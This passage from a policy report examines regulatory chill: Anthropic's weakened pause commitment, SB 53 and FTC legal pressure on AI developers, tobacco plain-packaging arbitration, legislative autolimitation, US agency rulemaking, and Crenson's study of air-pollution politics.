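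The footnote is only a partial defence. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protections, but Anthropic then had to press the government for regulation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to show that a particular competitor has gone ahead in this way before it proceeds. A reader who knew about the exception could still have expected Anthropic to use it openly in a particular case before removing the commitment.

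Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger because it required a sacrifice, and it might have pushed governments to act. A risk report that finds the danger too high but justifies releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision to weaken their own policies without adding comparable reports. If the main obstacle to pausing is that competitors will not stop, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

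Defenders reply that the old policy was unworkable. Williams and Freund, who first disliked the update but came to see it more favourably, compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks.

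This comparison makes the decision look better than it might if compared with Anthropic's other options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the roadmap's goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on competitors. Dropping the unilateral pause may have been reasonable, but competition doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few binding commitments.

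### Penalties for breaking a published framework

Until January 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little except its reputation. That month SB 53, which New York copied, took effect in California. The state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework.

Legal liability for published promises is meant to make companies keep them, but a company can also avoid a violation by promising less. Suppose one developer writes that it "will" test every model for a certain ability before release, and another writes that it "aims to". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, even to a company that intends to do the testing.

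In the other cases, opponents of a safety measure made the threat. Here the pressure comes from a law meant to strengthen safety, which makes the problem harder to fix. Removing the law's penalty would make firm promises less risky but also easier to break.

SB 53 limits how far companies can retreat. It requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot avoid liability by publishing none. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law mostly lets companies decide how strict their commitments are, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a demanding one.

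As in New York, the fine is probably too small to have much effect on companies of this size. A state lawsuit could cost them much more through bad publicity or by being used as evidence in private claims.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, may be a greater threat. It can act against deceptive practices, broadly statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It could therefore act against a company that advertises strong safeguards it does not have, even if the company has broken no AI law.

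Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a summary of Curi's article.

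The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), the day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies selling shares routinely warn investors about such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to change anything.

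The investigation could discourage disclosure. Investigators can compare a detailed account of an incident with the company's earlier assurances, and a voluntary report about a near miss can draw attention to a problem that outsiders would not have noticed. A company might respond by publishing only what SB 53 and similar laws require, and by having lawyers review internal reports before engineers circulate them.

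But silence is also risky, because a regulator may treat a serious omission as deceptive. The FTC's investigation followed criticism of incidents that the companies had not disclosed, and a company that had already published a full account would be harder to accuse of hiding the problem. The investigation's effect on disclosure will depend partly on whom the FTC pursues. Disclosure will look safer if the agency acts mainly against companies that concealed incidents, but companies will probably write fewer voluntary reports if it uses those reports to build its cases.

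The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, and real incidents prompted its investigation. Both facts are evidence against the investigation being another punishment of Anthropic, though some of the company's supporters may suspect that it is, because the FTC is part of the administration that Lin found had retaliated against the company.

### Signs of caution in 2026

Anthropic's documents contain the best available evidence that legal risk affects how companies word their promises. The company now has two main safety documents, a voluntary RSP and a Frontier Compliance Framework that helps it meet its duties under laws such as SB 53. The roadmap's ambitious goals are part of the voluntary policy, and Anthropic describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets rather than "hard commitments".

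This arrangement would suit a company worried about enforcement, because California would have a much clearer case if the company breached its compliance framework than if it missed a goal it had labelled nonbinding. Fear of penalties also fits the timing better than Hegseth's threat does, since SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

There are also ordinary explanations. One of the goals is to start "moonshot" research into new kinds of security, and no company could honestly guarantee the results. Anthropic may also have wanted to revise its voluntary policy without rewriting a legal document each time. It did not cite legal risk for version 3.0, and it described laws like SB 53 as one of the old policy's successes. Anthropic may have retreated in anticipation of legal liability, but there is little evidence that it did.

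The FTC's investigation became public seven months after version 3.0, so any effect would appear in later documents. No large developer appears to have said publicly that it weakened its framework because of SB 53 or the FTC, and a company would have little reason to admit it. A researcher could look for indirect signs by comparing each company's framework before and after October 2026. If the safeguards stayed the same but firm promises became statements of intent, or moved from compliance documents to voluntary ones, legal caution would be a likely explanation.

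Some would answer that nothing important is lost if enforcement scares companies out of making promises they might not keep. On this view, an unenforceable promise is worth little, and can do harm if it persuades governments not to regulate. Anthropic's pause commitment supports this argument, because the company removed it before it ever had to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

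But this argument goes too far. Anthropic says it built the ASL-3 safeguards because of the same unenforceable policy, and other companies copied the framework before any law required one. A promise can change a company's behavior for years even if the company would abandon it in the hardest case. Legal enforcement would not have guaranteed the pause either, because SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. And if Anthropic had faced penalties in 2023, its lawyers might have advised it to leave out the pause commitment.

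## Tobacco packaging and investment treaties: the most studied evidence of regulatory chill

Tobacco control provides better evidence of regulatory chill than most of the AI cases, which are so recent that few internal records are public and outsiders have to judge motives from dates and press statements. Researchers have had years to interview officials and obtain cabinet papers about plain packaging, which tobacco companies fought under investment treaties. New Zealand's government delayed its packaging law while it waited to see whether Australia would win its cases, and the prime minister said so. It is much less clear how often governments delay laws for this reason.

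### How tobacco companies used investment treaties

Plain packaging laws ban every design feature on a cigarette pack that they do not expressly permit. *Plain packaging of tobacco products* (Cohen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a drab green-brown pack with health warnings and a brand name in a plain font. Where advertising and shop displays are already illegal, the pack is one of the few places left to promote a brand, so tobacco companies had a lot to lose from these laws.

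Tobacco companies also had fewer ways to lobby than most industries, because the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Investor-state arbitration gave the companies another way to challenge those policies.

A company can sue a country only if that country has an investment treaty with one where the company has a base. It notifies the government of its claim, for example that a law has destroyed the value of its trademarks without compensation. Arbitrators then decide whether the treaty covers the dispute and, if so, whether the law breached it. Neither side has an ordinary right of appeal. Berge and Berger, in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, calculated that cases took 3.8 years on average.

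Investors received about US$16 million on average in 159 public awards up to January 2012, according to a study that Berge and Berger cite. But one tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay almost US$1.8 billion, roughly the size of its health budget. A finance minister might reasonably worry about an award that large even if it is very unlikely.

In 1994 the Canadian government was planning to introduce a plain packaging law for tobacco, before any tribunal had considered such a law. Two American tobacco companies threatened claims under the new North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and Canada dropped the plan. Researchers who studied the decision concluded that the threats strongly influenced it.

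Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco packaging rules when Philip Morris challenged them under investment treaties, and both governments won. The company sued Uruguay in 2010 over graphic health warnings, under Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland, and began a claim against Australia in 2011 over plain packaging, under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal in the Australian case decided in December 2015 that it had no jurisdiction, so it never considered whether plain packaging breached the treaty. Uruguay won on the merits in 2016, but it probably could not have paid for its defence without help from the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg.

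After heavy lobbying by tobacco companies, several countries also challenged Australia's law at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring cases. The last legal challenge to the law ended in June 2020, again in Australia's favour.

### New Zealand waits for Australia

New Zealand's government said in March 2011 that it would consider following Australia on plain packaging. In April 2012 it announced that it would introduce the policy, subject to consultation. Tobacco companies threatened to sue and claimed that compensation could reach billions of dollars. Crosbie and Thomson (2018), in *Regulatory chills*, used government documents, media reports and interviews with policymakers and health advocates, and found that the government took a "wait and see" approach until two challenges to Australia's law were resolved.

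Cabinet papers support this account. Kelsey obtained many of them, heavily redacted, for *Regulatory Chill* (2017). In February 2013 ministers decided to introduce the law, noting that they could delay it if the Australian cases were still open. Prime Minister John Key conceded at about the same time that the litigation was holding the law up, and said it might not go ahead if Australia lost. When the bill was ready that December, it had no start date, and a cabinet committee recorded that decisions on timing would have to "take into account the progress of legal proceedings" at the WTO.

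A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in August 2014, and the government then took no further action on it for more than a year. Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its case against Australia. The law took effect on 14 March 2018, the latest date it allowed.

That was 53 months from announcement to passage. The University of Otago (2018) compared this with 18 months in Australia, 22 in Ireland, 35 in the United Kingdom and 20 in France. Kelsey's figures differ because she counts to the day each law took effect and, for New Zealand, starts with the government's tentative statement of March 2011. By her count, Australia took two and a half years, from April 2010 to December 2012, and New Zealand took seven. New Zealand took nearly three times as long as Australia on either count.

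The comparison with Britain depends much more on the starting point. According to *Standardised tobacco packaging*, a British case study, the House of Commons approved the policy more than six years after it was first proposed. In New Zealand, a parliamentary committee first recommended plain packaging in November 2010, 70 months before the law passed. New Zealand was therefore slightly faster when both are measured from the first proposal.

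Crosbie and Thomson estimate that the threats delayed New Zealand's law by three years, which is about the difference between its 53 months and Australia's 18. The average for the other four countries is about 24 months, which would make the delay closer to two and a half years. But Britain's timing may not be normal either. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Threats and allegations* records that British American Tobacco had warned the British government of "numerous claims from foreign investors", and Crosbie and Thomson think Britain also held back because of the case against Australia.

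### Whether the threat caused New Zealand's delay

Kelsey argues that the government was "luke-warm" about plain packaging before anyone threatened it. Its first, noncommittal response came three months before Philip Morris filed its claim against Australia. The governing National Party, traditionally the party of business, took up the policy partly because it had promised to in return for the Māori Party's support in Parliament. Smoking-related illness was killing more than 600 Māori a year, and the Māori Party's co-leader, Tariana Turia, pushed the law forward as associate health minister. She retired in 2014, and after that year's election National no longer needed her party's votes.

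The lawsuits were probably more than an excuse for a reluctant government, because the government revived the bill once the legal danger appeared to be falling. If reluctance had been the whole explanation, the bill should have died after 2014, when the Māori Party lost its leverage. Cabinet approved work on detailed regulations in November 2015, a month before Philip Morris lost to Australia, so Australia's win cannot have prompted the decision. Officials pointed out in their paper that Britain and Ireland had passed similar laws without facing an investment or WTO claim, and Kelsey thinks this was decisive.

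Doubts about the law's legality do not explain the delay well, because by 2014 at the latest officials were saying that the bill was consistent with New Zealand's trade obligations. New Zealand was also less exposed than Australia, because it had fewer treaties, and the only active one devoted to investment had an exception for public health. Officials put the cost of defending an investment claim at NZ$3–6 million, which a rich country can afford. The industry's talk of billions in compensation may have mattered more. Even a 1% chance of having to pay NZ$1 billion is an expected loss of NZ$10 million, more than the estimated cost of the defence.

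The companies and their allies also warned that plain packs for cigarettes could lead to plain packs for wine and infant formula, which New Zealand exports. Kelsey believes this worried National, with its base among farmers, more than smoking did. The warning was closer to lobbying than to a threat, so some of the delay may have had nothing to do with arbitration.

Kelsey is not a neutral observer, since she advised Māori claimants who opposed a large trade agreement that New Zealand was negotiating, and she says the government buried her report on trade treaties and tobacco. But the cabinet papers show, independently of her opinion, that ministers privately recorded before they acted that they might delay the law because of litigation. This is better evidence of motive than anything available in the AI cases. This was probably anticipatory retreat. The government's lack of enthusiasm helps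 explain why the threat worked, since Australia went ahead while facing an actual claim.

New Zealand could reasonably defend its caution, since waiting let it learn from Australia's cases without paying for them. In a related hearing, a government expert described such choices as "prudent decisions based on risk assessment". That description fits less well after 2014, when officials already thought the law was sound, and it leaves out the people who took up smoking while the government waited. But ministers could have held back without being cowardly or badly advised, if they gave more weight to a possible large payment than to health benefits that would arrive slowly.

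### Whether other countries held back

The political scientist Jennifer Tobin found that other states held back on cigarette packaging rules even though Australia and Uruguay won their investment treaty cases. Berge and Berger cite her work among several accounts of similar hesitation in Guatemala, Honduras, Chile, Namibia, Gabon, Togo and Norway. The cost of Uruguay's defence may matter more to a small country than Uruguay's victory.

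*The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (Moehlecke 2019) provides more systematic evidence by comparing the anti-smoking policies at issue in the Philip Morris cases with others that no company had challenged. The challenged policies spread significantly more slowly across countries, and both rich and poor countries delayed them. But the effect was limited to particular policies and varied between countries.

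Her comparison answers the objection that the slower governments simply disliked tobacco control, since they should then have been slow to adopt the unchallenged policies too. It does less to rule out the possibility that the companies chose to challenge the newest and most demanding measures, which might have spread slowly anyway. The public announcements help address this second objection, because several governments said they were waiting for the cases to end.

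South Africa also delayed plain packaging while the cases against Australia were open. Milsom and colleagues interviewed 36 of the 74 people they invited. For food and alcohol, however, the interviewees described more anticipatory chill from trade rules than from investment treaties. No food or alcohol company was reported to have threatened an investment claim, though companies argued that new rules would breach South Africa's trade obligations.

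Officials who write labelling rules encounter trade law much more often than investment law, even though a company can bring an investment claim itself but needs a government to go to the WTO. Governments can question each other's proposals in a WTO committee before they become law. Between 1995 and 2016 they questioned 250 measures meant to protect human health or safety, 93 of them on food, drink or tobacco. South Africa had also ended 12 of its investment treaties by the time of the interviews, though another 12 remained in force.

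### What regulators and statistics show

Côté surveyed and interviewed Canadian health, safety and environment regulators, and also found that trade law mattered more than investment treaties. She found little consistent evidence of chill, although Canada seemed a likely place for it because foreign companies had brought many NAFTA claims against the country. Only 12% of the regulators were aware of any threat of an investment dispute, and 42% of those who knew of NAFTA disputes said the disputes had no influence on their work. The regulators paid more attention to the WTO than to investment treaties, and more still to matching American rules and international standards. Tobacco regulators Côté consulted in other countries gave similar answers.

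She also found that Canadian rules on health, safety and the environment became stricter between 1998 and 2013. This is evidence against a general collapse of regulation, but the rules might have become even stricter without NAFTA.

Berge and Berger looked for chill in 112 countries that had each faced at least one investment claim. They counted the environmental laws, regulations and policies each country issued every year from 1990 to 2017, and checked whether the number fell while claims were pending or after the country lost one. Their data covered 855 claims, 133 of them about environmental measures. They chose environmental rules partly because they expected chill to be easy to find there.

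Berge and Berger found no overall effect from pending or lost cases. But countries with the most capable bureaucracies, such as Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued fewer environmental rules as pending claims increased. Countries with weak bureaucracies issued more, which they call "regulatory heating". They suspect that in a well-run government, news of a claim reaches the people drafting similar rules, who pause while lawyers assess the risk. In a badly coordinated government, the drafters may never hear of it.

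The result for capable states is somewhat fragile. It disappeared when Berge and Berger used the number of rules instead of its logarithm, though it held in most of their other checks. The published version, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (2021), reports the same general pattern, with a stronger negative relationship in states with high bureaucratic capacity.

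Share prices give some support to this pattern. Maffett, Milone and Rao (2025), in *The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations*, found that when a foreign investor challenged an industry-wide rule, the shares of companies in that industry rose significantly, mainly in developed countries. Domestic companies gained too, although they had no easy access to arbitration and so could not expect compensation. Shareholders apparently expected the challenge to discourage costly regulation, and Maffett and colleagues conclude that arbitration does deter it. But share prices only reflect what investors believed, and investors may have believed in chill because so many people talk about it.

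*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2020) found that governments had also cancelled about 24% of the regulations that companies disputed, although losing a case only obliges them to pay compensation. Some may have acted after losing, which would not be anticipatory. Moehlecke and colleagues argue that companies whose supply chains are closely tied to a country's economy have the most influence over such decisions. If so, some governments may be responding to the company's economic importance rather than to the lawsuit.

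### Why case studies find chill more often

Researchers who study single cases usually find chill, while those who use statistics find it only in some places. Much of the difference comes from how cases are chosen. Berge and Berger point out that researchers often seem to pick a dispute because the government backed down. Neither side has much reason to publicise a retreat, so the known cases are probably extreme. Clear cases of a government resisting chill are also hard to find, because a government that regulates as usual may have weighed the threat and rejected it, or may never have thought about it.

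Statistical studies can miss regulatory chill. A count of new laws doesn't distinguish weak laws from strict ones or show which laws officials never proposed. Berge and Berger also looked only at the country that a company sued, so if the Philip Morris case slowed regulation in New Zealand but not Australia, their data would show no chill. They could not test the effect of threats that never became formal claims, because no complete record of such threats exists.

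An average across states can also hide chill, because states respond differently. Suppose pending claims lead ten capable governments to issue two fewer rules each, and ten poorly coordinated ones to issue two more each. The average change is zero, even though half the governments held back. Berge and Berger found something like this, and many of the best-known case studies come from Canada, New Zealand and other countries with capable bureaucracies.

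The case studies and the statistics are therefore compatible. The case studies show that chill happens, and sometimes how, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. The statistics make a large, general effect on environmental rules unlikely, though they would not detect a delay like New Zealand's.

### The argument that people overuse the idea

Some lawyers think critics of investment treaties have greatly exaggerated regulatory chill. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II* (2016) observed that campaigners had given the Philip Morris cases "mythical proportions" as the perfect example of chill, then said very little when Australia and Uruguay won. Uruguay kept its law and was expected to recover its legal costs. Other sceptics complain that people use the term so loosely that claims of chill cannot be disproved.

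The victories refute the claim that tribunals would stop governments from controlling tobacco, but other governments could still have held back before the rulings. The industry's loss makes New Zealand's delay, if anything, more troubling, because the law could have been in force years earlier with no legal expense beyond a successful defence.

The complaint that the term "chill" is used loosely is harder to answer, because governments have many other reasons to avoid regulating a foreign company strictly, and these can be mistaken for chill. In the 1990s, British American Tobacco delayed completing a large investment in Uzbekistan until the government replaced planned tobacco rules with the company's own voluntary code and halved cigarette taxes. The company did not need a treaty to get these changes. In their review, Milsom and colleagues conclude that this kind of economic influence may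 be more widespread than chill from arbitration, and may weaken health policy more.

Berge and Berger add that some chill may be desirable. Countries sign investment treaties partly to restrain themselves, and a ministry that pauses to check whether a rule would breach one is doing its job. This is a good reason for a short review, but not for waiting years after the review has found the rule lawful.

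### What carries over to AI rules

The tobacco cases suggest that a threat works best on a government that was already unsure. Virginia's Cliff Hayes thought many AI bills were premature, and Colorado's governor had disliked his state's law from the start. The threat may still have mattered in such cases, since New Zealand's government was also lukewarm about its tobacco packaging law but passed it once the danger had receded.

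Berge and Berger's findings on state capacity may also apply to AI bills in US states. Virginia had a group that reviewed such bills for their risk to federal funding, much as Canadian ministries vet proposals for trade risk. A state without such a group might pass the same bill because nobody noticed the risk. Chill may therefore be most common in the states best able to write good AI rules.

Moehlecke's method would suit American AI laws, because the December 2025 order targets some kinds of state law more than others. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have collapsed while chatbot laws have spread rapidly, which resembles her result for tobacco. However, the order's drafters may have spared child safety because it was already popular.

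American courts do not usually make a state compensate companies for lost profits, so states that regulate AI do not face the multibillion-dollar awards that tobacco companies talked about. Their main financial worry is losing federal grants, and a state that won in court over its AI law would not necessarily get them back.

Unlike an investment award, a ruling by a US appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its region, so a single ruling on an AI law could reassure or discourage several states at once, depending on whether the law survived. New Zealand could wait for the outcome of Australia's case because Australia was determined to fight to the end. Colorado, however, replaced its law before the court could rule, so states that waited for that case may have learned very little.

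AI rules probably have weaker support than plain packaging did. By 2011 governments had decades of evidence that smoking kills, an international treaty that committed them to act, and an industry that few politicians wanted to defend in public. With AI, many governments are competing for investment from the industry, and the evidence on catastrophic risk is still disputed. The kind of threat that delayed a tobacco law by three years might stop an AI law.

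## Parliaments, regulators, cities and climate alliances that held back before being forced to

Governments hold back because of investment treaties, but also because they expect their own courts to overrule them, and companies hold back because they fear prosecutors. The evidence below covers parliaments, US federal agencies, American steel towns and an alliance of insurers. Giving way early seems to have prevented a challenge in some of these cases, but in others the challenge came anyway.

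### Parliaments that expect a court to strike down a law

In France and Germany, politicians who lose a vote can take the new law to the constitutional court without waiting for it to harm anyone. Since 1974, any 60 members of either house of the French parliament have been able to refer a bill to the court before it takes effect. Knapp and Wright count nine referrals between 1959 and 1974, less than one a year, and 47 between 1974 and 1981, almost seven a year. A French government therefore now has to assume that the opposition will refer any controversial bill.

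Political scientists call it autolimitation when "the legislature censors its own behavior preemptively in anticipation of judicial review", a definition by Georg Vanberg that Engst quotes in *From Guardian to Policy Maker*.

Alec Stone Sweet studied this in *Judging Socialist Reform*, which compares Germany in 1969–1976 with France in 1981–1985, when new left-of-centre governments were trying to pass major reforms. He found that besides vetoing laws, the courts encouraged some solutions and undermined others, and governments began to debate their own bills in constitutional terms, much as judges would. But he chose periods of unusual conflict, so his findings may not apply well to ordinary legislation.

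A 1976 German law on workers' seats on company boards shows both anticipatory retreat and the difficulty of proving it. The governing coalition first proposed full equality between workers and shareholders. After constitutional lawyers raised doubts in parliament, the coalition gave the shareholders' side the deciding vote in a tie. One explanation is fear of the constitutional court, and another is that the smaller coalition party, the liberal FDP, had wanted a weaker law from the start. Employers challenged the law anyway, and in 1979 the court upheld it without deciding whether full equality would also have been lawful.

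Vanberg's model explains why parliaments give way on some bills and take risks on others. Courts cannot enforce their own rulings, so they depend on politicians to comply. The model has three steps:

1. The majority passes either the bill it wants or a milder one that the court would accept.
2. If it passes the bill it wants, the court upholds the law or strikes it down.
3. If the court strikes it down, the majority complies or evades the ruling, for instance by passing nearly the same law again.

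Evasion is risky only if voters respect the court and notice what the majority is doing. In a simplified model, E is the majority's gain from evading, K is its loss from a public backlash, and t is the chance that voters notice. The majority evades if E > tK. With invented values of E = 20 and K = 100, it evades if the chance that voters notice is below one in five.

The court's decision depends on whether it expects the majority to comply with a ruling. If it does, it can safely strike down a law it considers unconstitutional, so the majority foresees this and softens the bill. If the court expects evasion, a ruling against the law would mainly expose the court's weakness. It is then more likely to let the law stand, and a majority that foresees this passes the bill without softening it. Parliaments can therefore be expected to comply in advance on simple, well-publicised questions where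 the court is popular, and to take more risks on obscure technical subjects or where the public is on their side.

Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* opens with a case of defiance. In 1995, Germany's constitutional court ruled against a Bavarian regulation that put crosses in classrooms. Bavaria's parliament responded by passing a law that kept the crosses and told principals to seek a compromise if parents objected for genuine reasons. Many Bavarians disliked the ruling, so their politicians had little reason to fear a backlash.

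*Abstract judicial review, legislative bargaining, and policy compromise*, which sets out an earlier version of Vanberg's theory, concludes that the most important effects of such review are indirect and anticipatory, and that it makes bills more moderate. This is hard to test because a majority that softens its bill enough may never face the court. Engst writes that scholars, including Christine Landfried in her work on Germany, have "speculated" about the effect, and much of the evidence is indeed speculative.

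Schroeder's *Pushing boundaries* studied lawmakers who did not hold back. It examined German federal laws passed between 1977 and 2015 that the constitutional court later reviewed. Surprisingly, the court was less likely to strike down a law if lawmakers had dismissed credible advice that it was unconstitutional. Schroeder's explanation is that lawmakers who ignore such a warning show the court they are ready for a confrontation, which makes the court more cautious.

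If he is right, some parliaments that softened bills because of legal advice gave up provisions the court would have allowed. But lawmakers may ignore advice mainly when they have good reason to think it wrong or when voters strongly support the law, so a government that ignored its lawyers at random might do much worse.

Judicial review can also make legislators less careful. *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, by Ward and Gabel, describes how legislators can pass an irresponsible but popular law and rely on the court to overturn it before it does damage. Expecting to lose in court then leads them to pass a stronger bill, the opposite of autolimitation.

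### US agencies after defeats in court

American agencies have less freedom than parliaments to defy a court, so one might expect them to retreat sooner. The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under a 1966 law that Congress passed unanimously, its main job was to write general safety standards, including some that would force carmakers to develop new technology. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also gave it the power to order recalls of defective cars.

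Mashaw and Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* that the agency largely gave up standards in favour of recalls because of the legal environment, not pressure from carmakers. Courts decided ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. In the most important defeat, in 1972, a court sent back a rule requiring airbags or other automatic protection because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges were much more lenient about recalls. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980, and by the mid-1980s rulemaking had almost stopped. Mashaw and Harfst returned to the subject in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

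This was a poor trade for safety, since a 2008 study for Congress attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure. The agency had to repair the rules that courts rejected, but no court had ordered it to stop writing others. If Mashaw and Harfst are right about the cause, its retreat from writing rules was a case of precedential chill.

Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, told a Senate subcommittee that the dates do not fit the claim that court losses led the agency to write fewer rules. The agency lost three cases in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year over the next four years, slightly more than in the four years before the defeats. Its proposals dropped sharply only after October 1974, when Congress overrode a rule that had led carmakers to install devices that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened a seat belt. Drivers hated the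 devices. The agency's budget was also shrinking, and it had already written standards for most parts of a car.

Coglianese also questioned the recall figures, because they include recalls that manufacturers started themselves. Defect recalls that the agency initiated fell immediately after the 1972 defeats. The agency recovered from the dummy ruling in about nine months by reissuing the rule with new specifications.

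Officials' statements from the time give mixed evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits slowed the agency. In hearings that began in 1974, officials defended their slow pace by telling Congress that almost every rule was likely to be challenged in court. Two years later, a House committee report written in consultation with the agency attributed the delay to industry resistance, weak public support, political interference and other causes, but did not mention the courts. The officials' testimony is weak evidence of motive because they were answering complaints about delay and had an obvious reason to blame judges.

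Coglianese's timing argument is strong against a sudden collapse in 1972, but like the counts of state AI bills, it cannot show whether the rules became less ambitious. Mashaw and Harfst found that the rules were less ambitious by the time rulemaking revived around 2000. The new rules mostly copied foreign standards or required technology that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, so carmakers had little reason to sue. In the decades after the mid-1980s, the agency lost only one case over a rule, to challengers who thought the standard was too weak. Coglianese estimated that only about 2% of the agency's rules had ever led to a court decision, but the figure would also be low if fear of the courts had led the agency to write milder rules.

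The wider ossification thesis holds that court review and other procedures have slowed federal rulemaking until it barely works. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested it on 2,792 rules proposed from 1950 to 1990 by the Department of the Interior, which regulates subjects such as endangered species, national parks and mining. They compared the years before and after 1975, roughly when courts and presidents had begun to supervise agencies more closely.

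| | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed and finished per year | Baseline | Over 50% more |
| Proposals that became final rules | About 89% | About 88% |
| Finished within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Time to finish 90% of rules | About one year | About two years |

The department wrote more rules and abandoned hardly any more of its proposals, but it took much longer over them. Some of that time went into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer public comments. Much of the growth in the number of rules came from the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which gave the department a large new task, so the increase could easily hide a retreat in its other work.

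Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test whether agencies had decided not to propose controversial rules, which is the main gap in their study as evidence on anticipatory retreat. Richard Pierce, a law professor, objected in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets for their rules, so taking two years to finish a rule may well be too slow. Evidence from the states looks similar to the federal evidence. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that the agencies still issue many rules.

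### The SEC's climate rule

A more recent American case shows an agency cutting a rule before any court had considered it. In March 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell their investors, proposed that listed companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The proposal covered three kinds:

- Scope 1: emissions from the company's own operations
- Scope 2: emissions from the energy it buys
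- Scope 3: indirect emissions from its suppliers and customers, which for many companies make up most of the total

The final rule of 6 March 2024 dropped Scope 3. It required only larger companies to disclose Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only if those emissions were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

Fear of a lawsuit probably contributed to the SEC's decision to cut Scope 3 from its rule. Three months after the proposal, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and opponents quickly used this argument against the SEC. But companies had also complained that Scope 3 data would be expensive and unreliable, and farmers worried that the large companies they supplied would demand emissions figures from them. These practical objections might have led the SEC to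 cut Scope 3 even without a legal threat.

Despite the cut, Republican-led states sued on the day of the vote, and business groups followed. Environmental groups, which thought the SEC had removed too much, also sued but later withdrew. In April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule while the litigation continued. In March 2025, under leadership appointed by Trump, it voted to stop defending the rule. The appeals court put the case on hold that September without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

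Scope 3 was only one of the opponents' complaints. Many of them argued that the SEC had no authority to require this kind of climate disclosure, so they had reason to sue over any version that required much. The narrower rule might still have been easier to defend in court, but a new administration stopped defending it before a court ruled on it.

### Steel towns and clean air

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) sought to explain why some American cities ignored dirty air for years after others had acted, though no lawsuit was threatening them. Lukes's *Power* (1974) treats the study as a model of how to investigate something that did not happen.

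Crenson first showed that differences in pollution levels and population could not fully explain the delay. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, but US Steel alone had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity.

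Crenson found that US Steel rarely intervened in Gary's debate over pollution. For a long time, its reputation kept anyone from raising the subject. When campaigners did raise it, company executives agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One campaigner told Crenson, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" Gary eventually acted, largely because the state or federal government might step in, and even then the company influenced the law's content without openly lobbying.

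Two cities are too few to settle the matter, particularly since Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not when it passed its law. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about pollution. A strong party usually made it less likely too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few favours to hand out. But where industry was thought powerful, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, apparently because the party could use it to bargain with industry.

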